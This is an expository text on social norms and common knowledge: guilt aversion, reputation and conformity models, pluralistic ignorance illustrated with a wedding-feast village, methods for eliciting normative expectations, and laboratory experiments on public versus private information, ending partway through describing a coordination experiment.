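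It makes sense for Ana to trust Ben only if she thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to share. If she trusts him, he can infer this, so b is at least 0.5 and he shares. Ana can work this out too, so she trusts him. Her action reveals her first-order belief, which changes his second-order belief and therefore his choice.

The argument assumes that Ana knows how strongly Ben feels guilt, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit may be unrealistic outside families and friendships. A later section describes experiments that have tested the more basic claim that people dislike disappointing others' expectations.

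### When people disagree about what is right

This kind of guilt depends on what Ben predicts, not on what he approves of. *Social Norms with Private Values* (d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2020) models approval instead. In its game, one person has 10 euros and chooses how much to give to another, who receives double that amount. The doubling makes the right amount debatable, since giving 3 makes the two nearly equal, giving 5 splits the original money evenly, and giving all 10 produces the largest total.

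The giver wants to keep money but also to stay close to an amount N that she considers appropriate. She minimises

x + (N − x)²/2θ

so she gives N − θ, or nothing if that is negative. A higher θ means that she is more selfish. N is a weighted average of three amounts:

- what she thinks is right (r)
- what she thinks others consider right on average, with weight α
- what she thinks others give on average, with weight β

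Her own view gets the remaining weight, 1 − α − β. If everyone's expectations are correct, the average gift is E(r) − θ/(1 − β), where E(r) is the average view of what is right, and each person gives

x = r + (α + β)(E(r) − r) − θ/(1 − β)

Suppose the average view is that 5 is the right gift, and that θ = 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. Someone who agrees with the average gives 3.75, someone who thinks 3 is right gives 2.95, and someone who thinks 7 is right gives 4.55. The last two people's views differ by 4 but their gifts differ by only 1.6, because other people's views and behaviour move both gifts towards the middle.

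d'Adda and colleagues also assume that α falls as disagreement grows, since people care less about others' opinions when those opinions are all over the place. If α fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the average view stayed at 5, the gifts would change as follows:

| Own view of the right amount | Gift when α is 0.4 | Gift when α is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 4.55 | 5.15 |

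A weaker norm need not make people more selfish overall, because those who want to give little give less, those who want to give a lot give more, and the average stays the same. Bicchieri, by contrast, argues that people use ambiguity to pick whichever version of a norm suits them. The model could allow for this if disagreement also raised θ, and d'Adda and colleagues acknowledge that this would make people more selfish. Their experiment, covered later, varied both the average and the spread of the opinions that givers saw.

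This function improves on Bicchieri's by including personal views and letting expectations matter by degrees. But it loses an important part of her definition because it adds the influences together, so a person who expects nobody else to give is still fully influenced by what others think is right. In Bicchieri's account, she should lose the wish to comply, because one of the two expectations is gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists still need to work out a general model of how the two kinds of expectation interact, which should probably build on psychological games.

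### Caring about what others will conclude

People may also comply because of what others will conclude about them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish this motive from simple guilt by changing the trust game so that, even if Ben shares, Ana has a one-in-six chance of getting nothing and never learning why. Suppose Ben believes Ana was certain he would share. If he grabs, he expects her to put it down to bad luck, so fear of blame can't stop him. Simple guilt still can, because he would know he had let her down.

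In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2006 model, a person deciding whether to contribute to a public good weighs the material cost, the satisfaction of contributing, and the effect on her reputation. Observers can't see how public-spirited she is, so they infer it from what she does. Bicchieri and Sontuoso note that different inferences can lead to different equilibria.

For example, suppose contributing to a neighbourhood garden costs 8. Of ten neighbours, one gets no satisfaction from contributing, eight get 6, and one gets 7. Each neighbour's reputation is also worth as much to her as the satisfaction the others believe she gets from contributing. The neighbours know these numbers but not how much satisfaction each of the others gets.

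If only the keenest neighbour contributes, observers attribute 7 to her and an average of about 5.3 to everyone else, so contributing improves a person's reputation by only 1.7. This is enough for the keenest neighbour, who gets 8.7 in return for 8, but not for the eight in the middle, who would get 7.7. If those eight contribute too, observers attribute an average of 6.1 to the nine contributors and 0 to the one person who doesn't contribute. Contributing now improves a person's reputation by 6.1, so the eight get 12.1 in return for 8 and are willing to contribute. Both situations are equilibria because failing to contribute harms a person's reputation much more when nearly everyone else contributes.

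The equilibrium with nine contributors holds only if observers notice at least about a third of people's choices. Below that, the eight gain too little reputation to make up for the 2 they lose by contributing.

In this model, Ana's second-order belief is about what observers will think of her character. Bénabou and Tirole assume that observers admire generosity, so their model explains why people comply with a rule that others already value, but not why others value it.

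Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity shows how concern for reputation can make people follow a standard that hardly any of them prefer. In the version that Battigalli and Dufwenberg present, everyone has a favourite brightness of clothing, spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the fashionable brightness is 1. People dislike wearing anything other than their favourite, but they also dislike others thinking their favourite is far from 1. If onlookers take any other choice as a sign of extreme taste, everyone wears 1. Even someone whose favourite is 0 does no better by wearing it, because the loss of status offsets the gain in comfort.

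In Bernheim's model, the clothing standard lasts because tastes are private. If everyone's taste were visible, clothing would reveal nothing new and people would all wear their favourites. Everyone in the model is right about how many people privately prefer something else, but many real norms may depend on people getting this wrong.

### How a disliked norm lasts

Suppose that families in a village hold expensive wedding feasts. A family that skips the feast gains 2 but loses 5 times the share of villagers who sanction it. Villagers sanction a family only if they personally object to skipping feasts. Everyone believes that 70 per cent object, so each family expects to lose 3.5 by skipping and holds the feast. In fact only 20 per cent object, so a family that skipped would lose 1 and be better off by 1 overall.

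A villager cannot tell from the feasts how many people actually object. Families hold feasts whenever they think that more than 40 per cent of villagers object, so she would see the same feasts whether the true figure was 20 per cent or 70. From them she can infer only what people believe about each other's opinions. If she takes the feasts as a sign of real support, as the women in Bicchieri's veil example do, her mistake becomes even harder to correct.

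Villagers would correct this mistake if they saw someone skip a feast. If one poor family gained 4 from skipping, it would skip even though it expected to lose 3.5, and everyone would see how few villagers objected. A mistaken norm of this kind is therefore most stable where everyone would gain about the same amount from breaking it.

Telling people the truth would also work, even one family at a time. A family that learned that only 20 per cent object would expect to lose 1 and gain 2 by skipping the feast, so it would skip it even if no one else knew the figure.

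### Why private correction can fail

Now suppose that villagers sanction a family if they think *most villagers* object to skipping feasts, whatever they think themselves. Perhaps they want to look loyal, or feel a duty to uphold the group's standards. Since everyone believes that 70 per cent object, everyone would sanction the family, and the penalty for skipping a feast would be the full 5.

If a researcher privately tells one family the true figure, the family learns that few of its neighbours mind if someone skips the feast. But the neighbours still believe the old figure and would sanction the family for skipping. The family would still lose 5 by skipping, so it holds the feast.

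The feasts would continue even if the researcher visited every family separately. Every villager would then know that most people don't object, so nobody would sanction anyone. But each family would think the others still believed the old figure, so it would expect to lose 5.

A rule-breaker no longer exposes the mistake either. If a family skips a feast before anyone has heard the true figure, every villager sanctions the family, including the 80 per cent who don't mind. Anyone watching would probably conclude that support for the feasts was even stronger than they had thought.

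Announcing the figure at a village meeting would work better, because each family would see the others hear it. A family will skip the feast if they expect fewer than 40 per cent of villagers to sanction them, so they only need to think that more than 60 per cent heard and believed the announcement, which is less than full common knowledge. Their decision depends on a third-order belief, namely what they believe their neighbours believe about what villagers think.

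The announcement would work less reliably if people sanctioned only because they expected everyone else to. Sanctioning would then itself be a coordination game, and villagers could keep it up even if they all knew that nobody objected to the behavior they were punishing. The announcement might give them an occasion to stop together, but it wouldn't guarantee it.

Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, gives a more general account of why public information has a stronger effect. In this model, people are unsure what behaviour is appropriate. Each has a private impression of it and assumes that others' impressions are noisy readings of the same standard. A person then learns what an earlier group thought on average. If she learns this privately, it changes her view of the standard and therefore her guess about other people's impressions. If everyone learns it,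 she also expects others to revise their views.

How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose that private impressions are as noisy as the standard is uncertain, and that the earlier group had eight members. By Lin's formulas, if the average they report is higher by 1, her estimate of what others think rises by 0.8 when she alone hears it and by 1.76 when everyone does. (The effect can be larger than 1 because people's reported opinions stay close to what everyone assumed at the start. A small change in them is therefore a sign of a larger change in the impressions behind them.)

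Private information still has some effect in Lin's model because the recipient assumes that other people's impressions point the same way as the news. In the second version of the village, it has no effect on the feasts because each family knows that its neighbours still rely on the uncorrected figure.

### Wrong beliefs in equilibrium

Psychological games seem a natural way to model such a village, since people there act on beliefs about beliefs. In the standard solution, the psychological Nash equilibrium defined by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, each person's strategy is the best reply to her beliefs, and her beliefs of every order are correct. *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, a 2016 paper on a related framework, points out that testing for such an equilibrium involves only those beliefs in which everyone correctly predicts the strategies, believes that everyone else does too, and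 so on. Pluralistic ignorance consists of wrong beliefs about other people, so a theory that requires correct beliefs at every level seems unable to describe it.

Economists still use this kind of equilibrium in applied work. *When the Norm is Wrong* (Chadha 2026) estimates how Indian households' decisions to take up microfinance depend on what they expect their neighbours to do, assuming that these expectations are correct given what each household knows. The "wrong" norm in the title is the assumption, often made by economists, that people respond to their neighbours' average behaviour. In Chadha's data, households respond mainly to the neighbours most likely to take up microfinance.

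The two versions of the village depart from equilibrium in different ways. In the first, families expect 70 per cent of villagers to sanction them, but only 20 per cent would. They are wrong about how others would behave, although the sanctioning never occurs. In the second, families expect everyone to sanction them, and everyone would. They predict each other's actions correctly and are wrong only about each other's opinions.

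One solution is therefore to treat opinions as private information, which people can be wrong about even in equilibrium. In Lin's model, people can make this mistake even when they reason correctly. Suppose villagers first assume that the proper amount to spend on a feast is 10, but their private impressions now average 2. If they give equal weight to the old assumption and their own impressions, they think on average that 6 is proper. Each villager also knows that the others started from 10, so she expects their views to be closer to 10 than her own. On average, they think that the others consider 8 proper.

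Everyone in the village reasons correctly from the same starting point, yet the village as a whole overestimates support for lavish feasts. This explanation assumes that the starting point is right on average across many villages or situations, so it would not easily explain a large mistake in the same direction everywhere.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest a looser concept, self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs only have to agree with what people observe. People mostly learn about actions from experience and rarely see what others believed, which weakens game theorists' common argument that experience makes beliefs correct. The first village is in such an equilibrium because nobody skips a feast, so nobody sees how few people would object. The equilibrium can therefore collapse once someone skips one.

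Another part of the same paper replaces equilibrium with rationalizability, which assumes that people are rational and believe others are rational for as long as the others' behaviour allows it. It doesn't require anyone's beliefs to be correct. These assumptions were enough to predict trust and sharing in the trust game, because Ana's choice revealed so much about what she believed. They predict much less in the village, where a family can rationally hold a feast or skip it, depending on how many villagers it thinks object.

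Both of the looser approaches allow for pluralistic ignorance, but neither can predict whether it will occur in a particular village. In the first version, any belief above 40 per cent keeps the feasts going. To find out whether villagers hold such a belief, and whether it is wrong, a researcher has to ask them what they think and what they think their neighbours think.

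## How beliefs about beliefs are measured

When researchers ask villagers what they think their neighbours think, it is hard to know whether to trust the answers. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, point out that guessing other people's views takes effort, so a respondent who earns nothing for accuracy may report her own view instead. Someone who skips village feasts may also claim that nobody minds, to excuse herself.

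Economists usually pay people for accurate guesses. This is simple for empirical expectations, because researchers can record what people do and compare the guesses with it. Researchers cannot observe what people think is right, so to pay for guesses about that, they need something else to compare the guesses with.

### The two-step method

In a 2009 study, Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao used other participants' stated opinions as the substitute. They studied the dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) divides a sum of money with another who has no say. As Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Experimental methods*, participants first say whether they think the dictator should split the money about equally, and earn nothing for answering. They then guess how many of the others said yes, and earn money if they are right.

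Suppose that 14 of 20 other participants said yes when asked whether people should split money equally, and that correctly guessing this number pays $2. Ana said no, but she guesses 14 and earns $2. A guess of 13 would have earned nothing, so she does best to name the number she considers most likely, whatever she thinks of equal splits. Her "no" is her personal normative belief, and her "14" is her normative expectation. If most participants had instead guessed about 6, the researcher would have evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

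A yes-or-no question about one action doesn't show how people judge the alternatives. Two people who both favour an equal split may disagree about whether giving slightly less is a small lapse or a disgrace. Later studies have asked about several actions or used a four-point scale. The wording also matters because "fair" and "appropriate" can bring different rules to mind. Charness and colleagues also warn that the method can indicate a norm where none exists, because people may agree on an answer even when they consider every option acceptable.

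### Untruthful first answers

A more basic worry is that people may not answer the first question honestly. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) call it a pervasive threat to survey and experimental data in *The Social Desirability Atlas*.

Suppose that only 8 of the 20 really favour an equal split, but 14 say they do. If the guessers know how people really feel and don't suspect exaggeration, they guess 8. The researcher then wrongly concludes that people underestimate support for equal splits. If the guessers do suspect exaggeration, they guess 14 and collect the money. The two steps then agree, but both overstate the support.

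Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, tried to induce this problem. They varied the threat of sanctions from third-party monitors in a variant of the dictator game, which in one treatment gave respondents a reason to misstate their views. The effect on the measured norm was small and not statistically significant. Exploratory results suggested that the effect depends on whether respondents are aware of the reason to misreport. The second step produces a wrong measure only if they also realise that others had the same reason.

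This is more reassuring for dictator games than for sexual behaviour or dangerous political opinions, where everyone knows why people might lie. Even if the guesses are sound, dishonest first answers misrepresent what people privately think.

### The matching game

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's method skips the first step. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2008) describes an experiment in which 115 people read about a dictator's options and rated each one on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then picked one option at random and paid $5 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in their session.

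Suppose Ana has to rate how appropriate it is to keep $8 and give $2. She finds it somewhat appropriate, but she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that this will be the most common rating and a 70 per cent chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will be. Giving her own opinion would earn her $0.50 on average, while answering "somewhat inappropriate" would earn her $3.50, so she answers "somewhat inappropriate".

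This is a coordination game with many equilibria, since any rating pays if enough people choose it. Krupka and Weber rely on Schelling's idea that people coordinate on a focal point, an answer that stands out to everyone. If a norm exists, the rating that reflects it should be the focal point.

One study compared two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions are the same, and raters in both versions considered an equal split the most appropriate. But when the dictator ended up with $8, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" for giving $2 in the standard version and "very inappropriate" for taking $3 in the bully version. Asking only about equal splits would not have revealed this difference.

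Other students then played the two games for real money. Excluding the few dictators who gave away more than half, 18 per cent chose the equal split in the standard game and 37 per cent in the bully game. The ratings had predicted the direction of this difference, which is good evidence that the ratings measure something people respond to.

### What the matching game picks up

It is less clear which belief the ratings express. Ana wants to match the others' ratings, not their opinions. If she expects them to base their ratings on what they think most people find appropriate, she needs a belief about their second-order beliefs, which is a third-order belief. Görges and Nosenzo note that the same argument can continue to the fourth order and beyond.

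The layers of belief often match, but they might not in the wedding-feast village once every family has privately learned how few people object to skipping. In the two-step method, each family would correctly guess that few others object. In the matching game, each might still rate skipping as inappropriate because it expects the others to answer based on the old, higher figure. The matching game would then measure opinion less accurately than the two-step method but better predict whether the feasts continue.

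People could also match on something unrelated to norms, such as the first box on the page. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral middle rating because it might have become a focal point of its own. Francesco Fallucchi and Daniele Nosenzo tested for this problem by attaching conspicuous smiley faces to some ratings. The faces generally made little difference. They caused some distortion where no clear norm existed, but according to Charness and colleagues, this did not recur in a second study.

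Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, hid the rival answer in the story itself. A doctor ignores a beggar after reading that people consider this "very socially appropriate". If payment made people seize on that phrase, those who could earn £1 for matching should have given higher ratings than those who could not. On a scale from −1 to 1, the averages were 0.29 and 0.28. (Both groups read the phrase, so it could still have influenced them equally.)

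Another possibility is that people bend their ratings to suit themselves. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, had 76 students play the dictator game and then rate the dictator's options, while another 38 rated them without having played. Each could earn €10 for matching one other person in the same role. These were some of the average ratings, on the same scale:

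| Dictator's choice | Spectators | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 10 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| Keep 8 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Keep 5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Keep nothing | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

No difference between the groups was statistically significant. With 38 people in each group, the study could have missed modest differences, but the dictators showed no sign of excusing selfishness. By contrast, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval found in 2014 that people who had broken their own standards of fairness later adjusted their personal judgments to fit what they had done.

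Payment may be part of the explanation. In another experiment, Fallucchi and colleagues told people truthfully that they had done better or worse than someone else at a typing task, then asked them to rate the idea of giving a bonus to the better performer. Without payment for matching, those who stood to gain rated it 0.71 on average, and those who stood to lose rated it 0.63. With payment, the two groups' ratings were almost identical.

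Payment seems to matter little when nobody has a stake in the answer. König-Kersting (2024) found in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* that more than 1,200 participants responded similarly regardless of how prominently the instructions mentioned payment for matching others' answers.

The method's complexity may be a bigger problem. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with 751 people. Almost half of those assigned to the matching game misunderstood the task at first. All the methods showed that people consider taking worse than giving, but the size of the gap differed. For divisions that favoured the dictator, it was 0.22 in the paid matching game and 0.43 when people gave their own judgment of what was socially appropriate. Uncertainty about how others will answer may push ratings in the matching game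 closer together.

Those simple judgments also predicted the behaviour of Krupka and Weber's dictators slightly better than the matching game did. But in an earlier comparison by Aycinena and his co-authors, which used other dictator games, the matching game predicted behaviour best, so no method is clearly the best predictor.

### Scoring rules

Researchers can also ask Ana directly for a probability. They then pay her using a scoring rule, a formula based on her answer and what turns out to be true. The rule is designed so that she can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

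Charness and colleagues describe one called the quadratic scoring rule. If Ana assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible answers, and answer j turns out to be true, a version that pays between $0 and $1 gives her

0.5 + pⱼ − 0.5 × (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose the researcher will draw one participant at random and check whether he said that the dictator should split equally. Ana thinks there is a 0.7 probability that he said yes. Her payments depend on what she reports:

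| Reported probability of "yes" | Payment if he said yes | Payment if he said no | Average, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 0.7 | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.70 |

She earns the most on average by reporting 0.7, the probability she actually believes. In general, misreporting lowers her average payment by half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities she reports and those she believes, so she loses little by exaggerating slightly, but the loss grows as she exaggerates more.

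This works only if Ana cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, she may report 0.5 to get a certain $0.75. One remedy is to pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize, because she will prefer a higher chance whatever her attitude to risk.

The same rule can cover more than two answers. In one study by Eugen Dimant and colleagues, participants distributed ten points over the possible contributions to a common fund, from 0 to 4 tokens. They did this once for what others had contributed (empirical expectations) and once for what others had said one should contribute (normative expectations). Participants also reported how confident they were. This helps distinguish someone who spreads her points evenly because she is sure that opinion is divided from someone who does so because she has no idea what people think.

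A scoring rule compares a reported belief with a fact. Beliefs about contributions can be compared with actual contributions, but normative expectations are again compared with what other people said. If their answers were untrue, this approach has the same weakness as the two-step method.

### The norm-drawing task

Even a full distribution for each action may not show how people's opinions about one action relate to their opinions about another. Suppose Ana thinks half the population considers it appropriate to empty one's plate, and half considers it appropriate to leave some food. She may believe that each person accepts only one of the two actions, or that half the people accept both and the other half accept neither.

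Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance*, designed the norm-drawing task to tell such cases apart. Participants first draw each set of views they think exists in the population, up to ten, by marking every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. They then divide 100 imaginary people among their drawings.

Payment depends on how far a participant's distribution overlaps with the average of everyone's distributions. Suppose Ana assigns 60 people to one norm and 40 to another, while the average is 50 and 30, with 20 on a third norm that she did not draw. The overlap is the sum of the smaller number for each norm, 50 + 30 + 0, so she has an 80 per cent chance of winning the prize. Her chance falls if she leaves out a norm that others draw or places people on one that nobody else draws. As in the matching game, she is trying to match other people's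 guesses, so a mistake that everyone shares would not lower her chance of winning.

The 820 American participants drew four to five norms on average, even for the dictator game, and no norm received more than 41 of the 100 people on average. The average of all the dictator game drawings looked much like earlier ratings from the matching game, so an average can hide considerable disagreement. The exact number of norms deserves less weight, because a screen with room for ten drawings may encourage people to draw more than one.

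### Projecting one's own view

People tend to think their own opinions are more common than they are, a bias psychologists call false consensus. Answers to unpaid questions are especially prone to it, but paying for accuracy may not remove it if people sincerely believe others agree with them. The two-step method may even encourage it by asking for people's own views just before they guess the views of others. Charness and colleagues report some evidence that the method is prone to this bias. They also report that Aycinena and colleagues avoided it with a variant in which people predict the whole distribution of answers and win a prize with a probability equal to the overlap between the predicted and actual distributions.

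A correlation between people's own views and their guesses does not prove that they are making a mistake, however. In Lin's model, a villager reasonably treats her own impression as evidence of what others think. (The same correlation is an objection to some experiments on guilt aversion.)

Projection also cannot easily explain pluralistic ignorance. If 80 per cent of villagers privately don't mind when someone skips a feast, projection would lead most of them to guess that others don't mind either. If they guess that others do mind, they do so despite any projection.

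### When asking changes behaviour

A researcher testing whether beliefs affect choices has to decide which to record first. If Ana first rates how shameful it is to keep all the money, she may then give more than she otherwise would. If she chooses first, she may report beliefs that make her choice look acceptable.

In the experiment by Erkut and colleagues, students who had already played gave much the same ratings as those who had not. Other researchers found that experience of the dictator game changed people's ratings of it, but not their ratings of everyday situations. Most of these checks cover the matching game, and far fewer cover the two-step method.

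Krupka and Weber avoided the problem by having different people rate the options and play the games. Their design therefore allows a comparison of one group's average ratings with another group's behaviour, but not of a person's choice with her own beliefs. Panizza and colleagues tried a compromise in which each participant drew norms for one game and then made decisions in another. But participants answered questions about punishment in the same game for which they had just drawn norms, so the drawing may have influenced their answers.

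## Laboratory experiments on public and private knowledge in coordination

Experimenters can avoid some of the problems with asking people about their beliefs by controlling what each player learns and observing what she does. If Ana joins a project with Ben after a public announcement, but not after a private message with the same content, the difference must come from how she heard the news. It is harder to tell whether the announcement changes what she believes about Ben's beliefs or whether she simply treats public announcements as a cue to act.

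### Messengers and loudspeakers

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, compared public and private ways of spreading news in four experiments. The experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if the day's price for them was high enough. As in the electronic mail game, the joint project could be good or bad, and a player needed to know more than that it was good.

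Players heard the price from a messenger or a loudspeaker, and the researchers varied what each player knew about what the other had heard. Two of the researchers later gave rounded figures for how many people chose joint work: Kyle Thomas in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), and Steven Pinker in a 2016 talk covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

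| What the baker knows | Thomas | Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| The price, but not whether the butcher has heard it | 15% | 10% |
| The price, and that the butcher has heard it but does not know she has | 50% | just under half |
| The price, and that the butcher knows she has heard it but does not know that she knows he has | 50% | just under half |
| The price, from a loudspeaker that both can hear | 85% | 90% |

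Both researchers gave a single figure for the two middle conditions together.

The results in those middle conditions are puzzling if people reason carefully about their partners. In the second row, the butcher has heard the price but does not know whether the baker has. People in the first row were in the same position, and only about 15 per cent of them tried joint work. A baker who predicted this correctly would expect to be left with unsold buns. If a failed attempt earns nothing, joint work has to pay nearly seven times as much as working alone to justify a 15 per cent chance of success, yet about half of the participants tried it.

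In the third row, the butcher is in the position of someone in the second row, so the baker has about a 50 per cent chance of finding a partner. Her prospects are roughly three times as good, but Bolander and colleagues note that participants in this line of research had trouble telling levels of shared knowledge apart, and that attempts to coordinate did not vary with the payoffs. Thomas likewise said that the figure for private knowledge stayed low when the researchers changed the payoffs or the number of people. In the joint project game, the payoffs set the threshold, so someone weighing up her chances should respond to them.

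Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, and that having it makes them willing to take the risk. The large jump between the last two rows and the indifference to payoffs both support this. But the loudspeaker condition was by far the easiest to understand. A participant who lost track of what the messenger had told whom could still understand that everybody had heard the loudspeaker, and might also have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

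The same group has since compared shared and common knowledge in other situations, including bystanders deciding whether to help and judgments about charity. Their *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019) describes people as highly sensitive to the distinction. These experiments show that publicity changes behaviour, but they don't show whether people who hear a loudspeaker form any beliefs about what others believe.

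### Judging what other people know

James Lee and Pinker came closer to measuring such beliefs with a story about two colleagues, Michael and Lisa, driving home from dinner. In one version, Michael invites Lisa in to see the view from his balcony. In another, he asks her outright to come over and have sex. Readers said how sure they were about what Lisa was thinking, what Michael thought she was thinking, and so on. Their certainty fell with each layer of belief after the hint, but stayed high at every layer after the blunt request. Lisa understands Michael in both versions, but only after the blunt request can neither of them pretend that he meant something else.

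De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of publicity itself. In their first study, 60 people read short stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one, they are gardening together when a car crashes in front of them. In another, only Edward is outside, and Sally's roommate phones to tell her about the crash and that Edward saw it. Participants rated their certainty, on a scale up to 100, that Edward was having each of several thoughts, from "A car crash just happened" to a statement with six layers of knowledge about knowledge.

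Averaged over all the stories, confidence after a public event was 88 per cent for the event itself, 76 per cent for two layers, 74 for four and 72 for six. Most of the decline came between the event itself and two layers. If people had worked through the chain two layers at a time and lost the same proportion of their confidence at each step, their confidence would have fallen to about 58 per cent by the sixth layer. Instead, they seem to have judged that the whole chain held, and lowered their confidence somewhat because the sentences were hard to follow.

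The researchers then used a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could be expected to follow. They asked participants to side with one of three commentators. The first thought that Edward and Sally had the knowledge however long the chain became, the second thought that they did not, and the third thought there was no way to know. After a public event, 38 of the 60 participants sided with the first commentator, compared with 14 when only one character knew about the other.

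A second study replaced the stories with cartoons of two security guards and a spilled coffee, which 57 people watched. When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 51 participants (89.5 per cent) accepted the 18-layer belief. When each guard saw it from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 10 did (17.5 per cent). The sample was small, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance. It is less certain that the gap would be as wide for other kinds of event, since all the cartoons were about the same spill.

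Strictly speaking, the question about 18 layers measures whether people think a belief is warranted, which is close to what Lewis meant by having reason to believe something.

People also saw nested knowledge where there was none. When the guards had no idea that anyone else had seen the coffee, participants should have had no confidence that either knew what the other knew, but their average confidence was between 30 and 36 per cent. Some of this may be reluctance to use the bottom of the scale, but that does not explain why 10 people accepted 18 layers of knowledge between two guards who had not noticed each other. De Freitas and colleagues compare the error to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know. Their participants seem to have assumed that each guard knew what the other knew.

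### The canteen game

Bolander and colleagues built a game that heavily penalizes a mistake like this, which has no consequences in a questionnaire. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each sees only her own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and her office. They would like to have coffee together, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices.

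Suppose Ana arrives at 8:50. Ben either arrived at 8:40 or will arrive at 9:00, so she cannot tell whether there is time for coffee. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows there is time, but Ben may be arriving at 8:50 and not know it. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that he knows. Each ten minutes earlier adds another layer of knowledge about what the other knows, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both are on time. As a result, no cutoff before 9:00 keeps them together every day, because they will sometimes arrive on either side of it.

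In the main experiment, 680 people started with $10 and played up to ten rounds online. After choosing, each player said how certain she was that her colleague had chosen the same place, and the penalties depended on her answer. For a player who reported the highest certainty, meeting in the canteen cost 1 cent, both going to their offices cost 2 cents, and ending up in different places cost $9.21. Two such players who always went to their offices would finish with $9.80 each. On average, participants finished with $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs got through all ten rounds with money left. Another 122 people, in two university classes, played a longer version without real money and did somewhat better, though many of them also went broke.

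About half of the players who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, compared with about 90 per cent of those who arrived at 8:40. When one player in a pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places almost half the time. These figures did not change much over the rounds, even among players who had already been penalized for a mismatch.

The penalties do not show that each player was choosing badly. Staying out of the joint project game is safe whatever the other person does, but in the canteen game, being alone in the office carries the same penalty as being alone in the canteen. A confident player should therefore go wherever her colleague is more likely to be. If Ana arrives at 8:40, her colleague has either arrived at 8:30 and almost certainly gone to the canteen, or will arrive at 8:50 and go there half the time. Her colleague is about 70 per cent likely to choose the canteen,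 so Ana is right to choose it too. At 8:50 the odds are close to even, and participants split about evenly. If only one player had switched to the office at every arrival time, she would have missed her colleague on most mornings, so both had to change to avoid the losses.

Participants' answers afterwards are better evidence of a mistake. Bolander and colleagues asked them what time would be safe for going to the canteen if they could have agreed on one with their colleague beforehand. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time, and about three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though many of them may have meant "common knowledge" in the everyday sense. Players who arrived at 8:50 were also too confident of a match, since the chance of one was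 close to 50 per cent.

One possible explanation is that people online could not be sure their partner had read the same rules. The researchers therefore read the rules aloud to a class of 12 students, who played an equivalent game with numbered cards and lost all their earnings if they failed to match. These students were more careful at the equivalent of 8:50, where only about 20 per cent took the risky option, but otherwise behaved much like the other participants. In interviews, most said there was a safe cutoff, although some saw the problem as they talked it through.

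Together with the butcher and baker experiments, these results suggest that people handle common knowledge well when they are told whether they have it, but badly when they have to work it out. Thomas and colleagues told players who knew what, whereas players in the canteen game had to infer it from their arrival times. People outside a laboratory usually have to infer it too. The canteen game had no public condition. If a loudspeaker had announced each morning that both colleagues were on time, players who arrived at 8:50 might well have gone to the canteen as readily as the bakers made buns.

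### Doubting a partner, or a partner's doubts

Coordination may fail because you have a low opinion of the other person or because you believe they have a low opinion of you. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, tried to separate these two causes using a disc divided into two black sectors and three white ones. The disc could be rotated or flipped at each pick, so players could not keep track of most of the sectors. But one white sector lay between the two black ones, and anyone who noticed this could find it every time.

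Each of 130 people in a laboratory at Warwick did three tasks:

- *Alone.* She picked a sector on two occasions and earned £5 if it was the same one. This showed whether she had noticed the special sector, as 58 per cent had.
- *Prediction.* She tried to match someone else's picks in the first task, for £2.50 a match. This showed whether she thought the other person had noticed it.
- *Coordination.* She and another person each picked a sector, and both earned £5 if they matched.

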